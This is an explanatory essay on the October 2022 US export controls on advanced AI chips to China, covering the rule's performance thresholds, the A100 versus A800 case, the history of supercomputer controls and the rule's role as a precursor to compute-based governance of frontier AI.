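# The October 2022 chip export controls as a precursor to compute-based governance of frontier AI

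## What are export controls, and how is computing power measured?

On October 7, 2022, the United States issued a rule restricting sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. BIS (2022) said the rule aimed to keep such chips out of China's military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. A year later, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Both measures used compute as a basis for regulating AI. Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, or the hardware that supplies it.

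Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite both measures as cases of compute governance already under way. A stronger claim is that the first helped to bring about the second: that a trade restriction aimed at China prepared the ground for governing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, through compute. It might have done so by defining AI hardware in numbers, or by giving one agency practice in policing those numbers. It might also have done little more than come first. The sequence of events cannot settle the matter, but everything else depends on it:

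- October 7, 2022: BIS releases the first rule, on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Its last provisions take effect on October 21.
- October 17, 2023: BIS releases two more rules. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, they refined the scope of the first and responded to public comments.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for very large training runs and computing clusters.
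- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the same month President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 19, 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect. As the law firm's briefing Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

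### How a US export control works

Congress set up the first comprehensive peacetime system of American export controls in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the system from 1949 to the current 2018 statute, which has no expiry date. Under that statute, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods, meaning products, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military applications.

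According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain goods that foreign companies make abroad. Whether exporting a covered item requires a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

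The first of these is a matter of looking the item up. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and every entry on it has an export control classification number, or ECCN. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out how to read one. In ECCN 3A090, the number that BIS created in October 2022 for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips are 4A090, since category 4 is computers. The remaining digits normally indicate the reason for control. (Here they are a poor guide: 090 falls in the range for national security, whereas the 2022 rule controlled the chips for "regional stability.")

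For most entries, the exporter then turns to a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the two meet means the shipment needs a license, unless one of several exceptions applies. For AI chips in 2022, BIS bypassed the chart and wrote the requirement for China into a separate paragraph. BIS also sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, which later rules use heavily. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 consist mostly of allies and partners.

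Suppose that in November 2022 a chip designer in California sells 1,000 of its fastest AI chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chips and sends them to a distributor in Singapore, which is to forward them to China, so the chips never enter the United States.

The Taiwanese chips are still subject to US export controls because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends those controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In GAO's account, the 2022 version applied if the maker had used certain US technology or software directly, or if the plant or a major component of it was the product of such technology. Advanced chip factories generally depend on American machinery, so the rule covers these chips. The designer compares their specifications with the control list and finds that they meet the definition in 3A090. They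 need a license because their destination is China. Sending them through Singapore does not avoid this, since the requirement covers reexports from one foreign country to another as well as exports from the United States.

The designer therefore applies for a license. BIS can refer the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency bodies and then to the president. BIS must decide the case or refer it upward within 90 days. It will probably deny this application, though, because it reviews it under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses the license unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overturn that default. The 2022 rule made an exception for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners have their headquarters in the United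 States or in groups A:5 and A:6, and BIS reviewed those applications case by case. The exception did not cover a Chinese cloud company buying AI chips.

If the designer ships the chips anyway, the law allows criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, according to Fergusson and his coauthors. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

If the order were instead for a slower chip, below the performance threshold in 3A090, the sale would ordinarily need no license, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put such chips under a lighter anti-terrorism control that does not cover China. The sale would need a license if the designer knew that the buyer meant to install the chips in a supercomputer in China. This is an end-use control, which requires a license because of how a product will be used, even if its specifications alone would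 not require one. BIS makes this requirement depend on the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of shipment, which is an obvious weakness.

The slower chip could also need a license because of who is buying it. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that face extra license requirements. A committee from several departments decides on additions. In October 2022 BIS extended the license requirements for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list to a much wider range of chips made outside the United States. It had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed China was using in nuclear explosive work.

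Controls on users and uses were the older tools, but BIS wrote in the 2022 rule that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it harder to tell which goods serve a restricted purpose. A control based on a chip's specifications avoids that difficulty. But it also restricts buyers with no military connection, and it works only if someone can state in numbers what makes a chip dangerous enough to control.

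### Counting operations

The AI chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Training an AI model means passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights a little at a time. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. Many of these calculations are independent, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is much faster than an ordinary processor.

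The basic unit of computation is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware performs it, just as kilometers measure distance and kilometers per hour measure speed. People often confuse the two, partly because chipmakers write "FLOPS" for the rate.

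An export control on chips has to use a rate, the chip's speed, because nobody can tell at the border how many operations a chip will perform over its life. A duty on AI developers can use the total number of operations in a training run, known as its training compute. The 2022 rule used a rate and Executive Order 14110 mainly used a total, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that the order simply copied the rule.

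A chip's speed also depends on the bit length, the number of binary digits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. For its H100, a leading AI chip of the period, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. A threshold in operations per second therefore has to specify the bit length or correct for it. One way to correct for it is to multiply the speed by the bit length. If halving the bit length doubles the speed, as it does here, the product stays the same.

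The H100's advertised speeds, including the 16-bit figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it, according to a footnote in the data sheet from NVIDIA (2024). Sparsity is a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, which helps only when the model's weights contain zeros in a suitable pattern. For ordinary training, the better figure is 989.5 trillion FLOP/s.

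Take a company with 20,000 of these chips that wants to perform 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros and the figure that Executive Order 14110 used for its main reporting duty. Chips never run at their full rated speed for months on end. They wait for data and for one another, and sometimes they break. Assume that the company gets 40% of the rated speed:

989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 20,000 chips × 0.40 ≈ 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

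10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 146 days

At 30% utilization the same run would take about 195 days. Anyone who used the advertised sparse speed by mistake would get 73.

A single H100 at 40% would need roughly 8,000 years, so the company has to link chips together. Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 2,000 gigabytes. Storing the weights alone fills 25 chips.

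Thousands of chips working on one job must keep exchanging partial results, and they sit idle if the links between them are slow. The speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips is its interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's NVLink connection and 128 for the standard PCIe connection. A chip that is fast by itself can still be a poor choice for a large cluster, which is why the 2022 rule's criteria included interconnect bandwidth as well as processing speed.

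### Why hardware attracts regulators

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these because it can be detected, counted and kept from particular users, and because few companies can produce it.

A large cluster is hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business had announced one with 20,000 H100s, the size in the example, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage or networking. Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Published algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips can also be counted and their specifications measured, while no comparable measure exists for a research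 team's talent.

The supply chain may be the most important of the four for an export control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometer generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and can change, but they explain how a US rule could affect supply almost everywhere. BIS needed the foreign direct product rule because TSMC and ASML are not American.

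Sastry and colleagues wrote partly to make the case for compute governance (several of them worked at OpenAI or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group), but they acknowledge its limits. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Finding a data center does not reveal which models are running inside it. To learn that, regulators would need its owners to monitor their customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns. BIS learns from a license application who will receive the chips and for what declared purpose, but not what the buyer goes on to train.

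## Why did the United States restrict AI chips in October 2022?

The United States had limited exports of fast computers for decades before October 2022, largely because they can help design nuclear weapons. The chip rule extended that practice to AI. A small group of White House officials was behind the rule. They had concluded, well before ChatGPT appeared, that computing power would decide which country led in AI.

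### Controlling computers by speed

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. In 1984 the United States and Japan added an agreement on supercomputers because their companies made nearly all of them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, describes the agreement as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers specifically to prevent weapons proliferation.

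Officials decided which computers to control by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994, after agreeing on the new level with its partner in the supercomputer regime (Federal Register, 1994). In 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers and put China in the third, along with Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers in that tier needed a license for anything above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers for anything above 7,000, although the policy was generally to approve the civilian sales.

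The government raised these limits as ordinary computers became faster. By March 2002, companies could ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China without an individual license, about 27 times the 1996 civilian limit. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office computers would have exceeded the 1996 limit. President Bill Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

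Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several slower ones. A House committee under Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this. It also found that private and state-owned companies in China were too hard to tell apart to establish who was using the computers. In one case that McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The machine went back to the United States in 1997. Inspections were supposed to catch such cases, but by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700, and Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced computers.

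The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned MTOPS in 2006, after the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, agreed on a new measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at because multimedia software uses them. This could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The old formula also rated clusters of ordinary processors as highly as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for weapons work.

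The new measure counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. BIS multiplied a computer's peak speed, in trillions of these operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, and set the control level at 0.75. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

BIS had stopped counting operations on short numbers, which AI later came to depend on, so its 2022 threshold for AI chips had to count them again. That threshold also included interconnect bandwidth. Officials had considered including bandwidth before 2006 but dropped the idea, because they found that every alternative to the 2006 formula was either hard to define or required too much confidential data from manufacturers.

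Between the two rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) focused on particular Chinese buyers. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported that in August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it would need a license to ship Xeon processors to certain Chinese supercomputing projects. BIS acted publicly in February 2015, when its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centers. NUDT had used American processors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported that Nvidia was also affected, since Tianhe-1A used its GPUs.

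The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added five more organizations, including Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers. BIS also disclosed that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had kept buying under another name, from four addresses that were not on the list, and tightened its licensing policy for NUDT from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added another seven organizations, including four more supercomputing centers and the chip designer Phytium.

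These earlier restrictions did not work very well. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the 2015 measures ended direct sales to the Chinese military but did nothing about sales through shell companies. NUDT's newer supercomputers still contained the banned Intel chips. If a listed buyer can reappear under a new name within weeks, the obvious alternative is to restrict sales of the chip to the whole country, as BIS did in 2022.

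### Why officials came to focus on compute

BIS stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers because the older controls had failed. Its choice to target AI chips has a separate history, which begins with AI researchers who had started to measure how much computing their systems used.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. It wrote that algorithms and data are hard to track, but compute is "unusually quantifiable." It considered the compute used to train a single model, the quantity Executive Order 14110 later used, more informative than the speed of one chip or the size of a data center. OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic research and did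 not propose any government restrictions.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, brought the idea into national security policy. Buchanan (2020), a CSET fellow, offered policymakers a framework of computing power, algorithms and data in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*. That summer he argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. CSET's *AI and Compute*, online by May 2022, discussed the growth trend OpenAI had reported.

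Ben Buchanan then joined the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalled arriving in 2021 as one of a small group with the same convictions about compute, along with Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. He had been persuaded by a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which gave mathematical support to the intuition that more compute produces better models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, seemed to confirm it. He said that many of the group had published on the subject in 2019 and 2020, and that developing the theory was easier than getting the government to act, which took until 2022.

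This is good evidence that the argument reached the White House, because Buchanan, one of the people who had made it in print, went to work there. He was looking back on a policy he was proud of, but his 2020 publications show that he already held these views. The evidence that particular papers had an influence is weaker. When he explained what had convinced him, he credited the scaling-laws paper and did not mention OpenAI's 2018 analysis.

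The influence of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, is harder to establish. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke there in 2021, and later said he had talked about how to make new technology work for democracies and their security. The speech shows that he had contact with the commission, but not that he got the idea of restricting compute from it. There is also little on the public record about what persuaded the Commerce Department, whose staff had to write the rule.

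### From a relative lead to the largest possible lead

The Commerce Department first told Nvidia and its American rival AMD about the new policy, in August 2022 letters restricting sales of their high-end AI chips to China. The news became public on September 1. The department had done the same with Intel in 2014, writing to the company months before it published anything. Allen explained after the October rule came out that the government had set a performance threshold that would apply to every seller, though many people had assumed that the new restrictions covered only Nvidia and AMD and their current products.

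Sullivan gave the reasoning in a speech on September 16. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible."

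A fixed threshold holds a country back much more over time than one that rises as chips improve. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. A country that always stays two generations behind has chips a quarter as fast as the best. If its chips instead stop improving, they fall to a quarter of the best speed after two generations, a sixteenth after four and a sixty-fourth after six. The MTOPS limits had risen whenever American computers improved. As Allen understood it, the administration planned to hold the new threshold constant, so the gap would widen as the best chips improved.

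Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that controls could achieve something like this. The United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year, and he said these had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than a preventive tool, because they could also harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

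Two weeks later, at a Brookings event, Chhabra described how the administration chose what to restrict (*Global China*, 2022, event transcript). He spoke of extending "absolute advantage." He said there was no point in restricting a technology that China could reproduce overnight or that a company in a third country would sell instead. His main example in computing was chipmaking machinery, which takes many years and a lot of money to copy.

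Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law clients included many of the affected companies, thought Sullivan's speech had changed what national security meant in export control. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), he said that controls since the Cold War had covered items with identifiable links to weapons, such as a component that can withstand radiation. A 2018 law required agencies to look beyond these items, but neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had explained on what principle. Sullivan's principle was that some commercial technologies deserve control because so much military capability depends on them. But the government had sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD before he spoke, so the speech was partly an explanation of what it had already begun to do.

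### The reasons BIS gave

In the October rule, BIS connected AI chips to military and police uses in China. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also cited autonomous military systems, including ones for electronic warfare and signals intelligence. The other uses it listed were calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance of Chinese citizens "without regard for basic human rights."

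Weapons design was the traditional reason for controlling computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests as well as a fast computer. China had carried out such tests. For a country with test data, more computing power can reduce the need for further tests and help conceal progress.

Still, the rule's threshold suggests that AI mattered more than the list of weapons implies. In 2006, BIS decided that only high-precision arithmetic was a meaningful measure for weapons-related computing. In 2022, it also counted low-precision arithmetic and targeted chips with fast connections to other chips, a combination that suits training large AI models. Allen similarly read the rule as a sign that the administration believed the more ambitious claims about AI's future.

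BIS did not cite accidents, or AI systems escaping human control, among its reasons for the rule. Every harm it did cite was something the Chinese government would do deliberately. The rule also put no limit on the compute that an American company could use to train a model at home. A government worried about accidents would have had little reason to leave out companies such as OpenAI, which had already built GPT-3.

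Buchanan's later account fits this. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not depend on any assumption about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking. At an earlier public event, recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he brought up safety when discussing the later executive order and a 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, but described the chip controls only as related to AI. His group expected AI to become much more powerful, and this was clearly part of their motive, but there is no sign that fear of AI escaping control shaped the rule.

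An economic motive is harder to rule out. When Jordan Schneider suggested that the United States might just want a long-term commercial advantage, Wolf replied that nothing in the rule indicated a purely economic aim. That is a fair reading of the rule, but Sullivan had said in his speech that staying ahead in science and technology was both a domestic and a national security issue, and he presented export controls as part of a strategy that also included $52 billion for the American chip industry.

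### Objections to the timing and to acting alone

After the letters became public in September, critics warned that the policy would help the Chinese chip designers it was supposed to hold back. By one estimate Nvidia accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China, which left Chinese designers with too few customers to catch up. Cutting off Nvidia's best chips would give them those customers. Allen accepted this argument but thought it applied only to the part of the policy that was public in September, because the October rule also restricted the design software, factory equipment and components that a Chinese competitor would need. His reply depends on those further restrictions working, and he acknowledged that China had been buying chipmaking equipment far in excess of expected demand, in anticipation of such controls.

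Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether Washington had acted too early and squandered influence over Chinese AI and weapons programs that it might have wanted later. Allen answered that this leverage would not last, because China could eventually catch up. In his view, the government was using some of its power to preserve the rest.

Companies' more immediate complaint was how little time BIS gave them. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day BIS announced them, and the last of the rule's provisions followed two weeks later. If BIS had issued the rule under the 2018 law's provisions on emerging technologies, it would have had to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS declined to do so, citing urgency, and invited comments until December 12, when the whole rule was already in force. Wolf called this awkward because nobody had been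 able to study the effect on supply chains. He also understood why BIS had done it, since Chinese customers would probably have used any warning to stockpile.

The lack of allies was a more serious weakness. Allen attributed much of the success of the Russia controls to the participation of every major chip-producing country except China. The United States consulted its allies before the October rule but then acted alone, only a week after Chhabra had called a multilateral approach crucial. The risk was modest for AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule covered chips made abroad and Taiwan's government indicated on October 8 that its companies would comply. The risk was greater for chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies could continue to sell what American companies could not. Lawfare called it imperative to bring both countries in. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion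 of Controls* (2023) was more skeptical, and argued that semiconductors prove countries cannot easily use their position in a supply chain as a weapon.

BIS had promised to replace its own controls with multilateral ones if an international export control group adopted them. The argument for acting first was that negotiations take time and China was already stockpiling. In 2025, Buchanan thought the administration had been too cautious. He said a more aggressive option would have been to extend the foreign direct product rule to nearly all chipmaking equipment bound for China, as the administration had done for chips, without waiting for the Dutch and the Japanese.

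## What exactly did the October 2022 rule control?

The October 2022 rule restricted AI hardware mainly through one short entry on the control list, ECCN 3A090, which defines the chips it covers by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. A few days after the rule's release, someone asked Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, which definition of AI the agency had in mind. Kendler (2022), in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*, replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence."

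### The two tests for a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- Transfer rate: the chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, counting all its inputs and outputs in both directions. Traffic to and from volatile memory, the chip's working memory, does not count.
- Processing: the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, comes to 4,800 or more. (BIS named this product total processing performance when it revised the rule in 2023.)

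A chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If its score varies by number format, the highest one counts. Nvidia's A100 scores 1,248 on its fastest 64-bit arithmetic but 4,992 at the lower precision that AI uses.

BIS also tried to block the easier ways to get around the rule's thresholds. Exporters had to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in any manual or brochure, excluding any gains from sparsity, so a company could not advertise one figure and report another. The transfer test covered any chip "programmable to have" the listed rate, so a software cap that the buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip. BIS also included formulas for analog chips and for processors that compute with light.

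The processing test matters because a faster chip finishes a training run sooner, and the transfer test reflects the need to link many chips for a large model. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the tests were paired on the assumption that performance equals the quality of each chip times the number a buyer can link together. Sheehan (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment soon afterwards, thought the rule would largely deprive China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale.

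Requiring both tests kept the control narrow. A graphics card for video games can calculate very quickly but usually has no fast link to other cards, and a network switch moves huge amounts of data but does little arithmetic, so neither met the definition. Kendler said BIS wanted to restrict only the most advanced chips then in existence, with the least possible effect on ordinary trade. But a manufacturer could take a chip out of 3A090 by lowering its performance on one test, however far it exceeded the other threshold.

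### Why the A100 needed a license and the A800 did not

NVIDIA (2021) gives the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity. Multiplying that by 16 gives 4,992, about 4% above the threshold. The chip's NVLink connection runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the transfer limit, and its standard PCIe connection adds 64. The A100 therefore met both tests by small margins. BIS seems to have deliberately set the thresholds just low enough to cover a leading chip of the day.

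Nvidia then made the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. According to Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for people selling Lenovo's servers, the only difference was that the A800's NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation model of the A800 lists the same speed.

| | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Processing score | Transfer rate, NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | Controlled by 3A090? |
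|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 300 | 4,800 | 600 | |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |

The A800 calculated exactly as fast as the A100. Its slower link was a disadvantage, but probably a small one. Suppose a training job spends a quarter of its time waiting for data to cross NVLink. Cutting the link's speed from 600 to 400 GB/s makes that wait 50% longer and the whole job 12.5% longer. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is on its way.

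NVLink also connects chips only within a server, up to 16 of them for the A100. Data going to another server normally travels through the PCIe connection and a network card, and PCIe ran at 64 gigabytes per second on both chips. BIS meant the transfer test to make large clusters harder to build, but a chip could fall below the test's threshold without any change to its connection to other servers.

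The rule set no separate ceiling on processing speed, so a chip of any speed could go to China without a license under 3A090 as long as its data transfer rate stayed below 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore broke no rule by selling the A800. Allen told the House science committee that Nvidia also developed the H800, a degraded version of its next-generation H100, specifically to comply with the October 2022 controls.

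### Computers, repairs and the last two weeks

A company could not avoid the chip control by selling the chip inside a finished server. ECCN 4A090 covered computers and their electronic assemblies if they contained even one chip over the 3A090 limit.

The August letters to Nvidia and AMD had left a gap because they bound only the companies that received them. One question to BIS concerned computer manufacturers that had bought A100s and built them into machines but had received no letter. Kendler replied that October 21, when 4A090 took effect, was the last day to ship such computers to China without a license. So for two weeks after the announcement, a server maker with A100s in stock could still legally send them to many Chinese customers.

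Chips that had reached China lawfully could stay there and keep running. BIS kept license exceptions for replacement parts and software updates. It also issued a temporary general license, valid until April 7, 2023, for companies that sent advanced chips to China only for assembly, testing or distribution and then sold them elsewhere. Companies headquartered in China could not use this license.

### What counted as a supercomputer

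The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64 bits), or 200 at single precision (32 bits), within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. BIS explained the volume using a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, so the space holds 400 racks on 6,400 square feet of floor.

The A100's fastest double-precision speed is 19.5 trillion FLOP/s:

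100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ (19.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 5,130 chips

If the A100's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, are left out, each chip performs 9.7 trillion double-precision operations per second, and reaching the threshold takes about 10,300 chips. The single-precision test also takes about 10,300. But the definition refers to a system's maximum theoretical capacity, which suggests that the tensor cores count and 5,130 chips are enough. Those chips would fit easily in the space the definition allows, since they fill about 640 eight-chip servers, fewer than two per rack.

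Kendler described machines above the limit as "exascale supercomputers," but exascale normally means 1,000 petaflops at double precision, ten times the limit. At 16-bit precision, though, 5,130 A100s have a combined peak of 1,600 petaflops (1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). BIS defined the limit in double precision, the standard measure for scientific computing, and set it low enough to include a large AI cluster.

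The volume limit presumably separates one tightly connected machine from computers scattered around a building, but it also let operators avoid the threshold by spreading out their hardware. With only one eight-chip server per rack, 400 racks hold 3,200 A100s, which reach about 62 petaflops. By BIS's own rack dimensions, an operator who paid for more floor space and longer cables could have built a bigger system without ever having 100 petaflops inside the specified volume.

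The rule used this definition in an end-use control, which required a license for a long list of chips and computers if the exporter knew they would help build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. The list included chips too weak to fall under 3A090, down to a processing speed of 8 trillion operations per second. The A800 was therefore still controlled for some uses. Selling 500 of them to a Chinese cloud company ordinarily required no license, but selling them for a cluster that the seller knew would exceed 100 petaflops required one.

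BIS allowed no license exceptions for this control, so even a replacement part for such a machine needed approval, and the presumption of denial applied. It was difficult to establish what the seller knew, because a customer's floor plan is usually not public, even if its computing capacity in petaflops is. Kendler advised sellers in that situation to ask BIS. The agency could also settle the matter by informing a company individually that sales to a particular customer required a license.

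### Goods made abroad and 28 listed buyers

BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in Taiwan. Both required a link to US technology or software, but their other conditions differed.

The version for advanced computing applied to chips and computers at or above the 3A090 and 4A090 limits, if the seller knew they were going to China, alone or inside another product. It also required a company headquartered in China that used US software to design a chip of this class to get a US license before sending the production technology to a factory abroad. BIS justified this by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese organizations had ended up in military use. The license requirement stopped Chinese designers from having TSMC make a substitute for the A100.

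The supercomputer version had no performance threshold. It covered any foreign-made product with the necessary link to US technology, even a slow chip or minor component, if the seller knew it would go into a supercomputer in China.

BIS also extended the existing foreign direct product rule for particular Entity List buyers to cover 28 organizations already on the list. They included seven national supercomputing centers, four universities, several chip designers and six AI or surveillance companies, among them SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS said it needed the extension because factories outside the United States make many of the supercomputer parts that depend on US technology. For example, Nvidia could sell an A800 from Taiwan to an unlisted Chinese internet company without a license, but it needed one to sell the same chip to SenseTime.

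### Chip factories and the Americans who help run them

A ban on buying advanced chips would achieve less if China could make its own. BIS therefore added a control list entry, 3B090, for 11 types of equipment that deposit thin layers of material on a chip. It also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knew that it would help to make chips at an advanced factory in China. A factory counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

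- logic chips (processors) at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or below, or with transistors that rise above the chip's surface
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the main working memory of computers, at 18 nanometers or below

Sellers of parts to Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking equipment needed a license as well.

These rules still did not apply to a Japanese or Dutch machine with no relevant American content. BIS partly closed this gap by requiring "US persons" to get a license before shipping such a machine to an advanced Chinese factory, helping someone else ship it, or servicing it. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. BIS relied on its existing power to restrict US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction.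 It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons even when the person involved could not tell what the chips were for.

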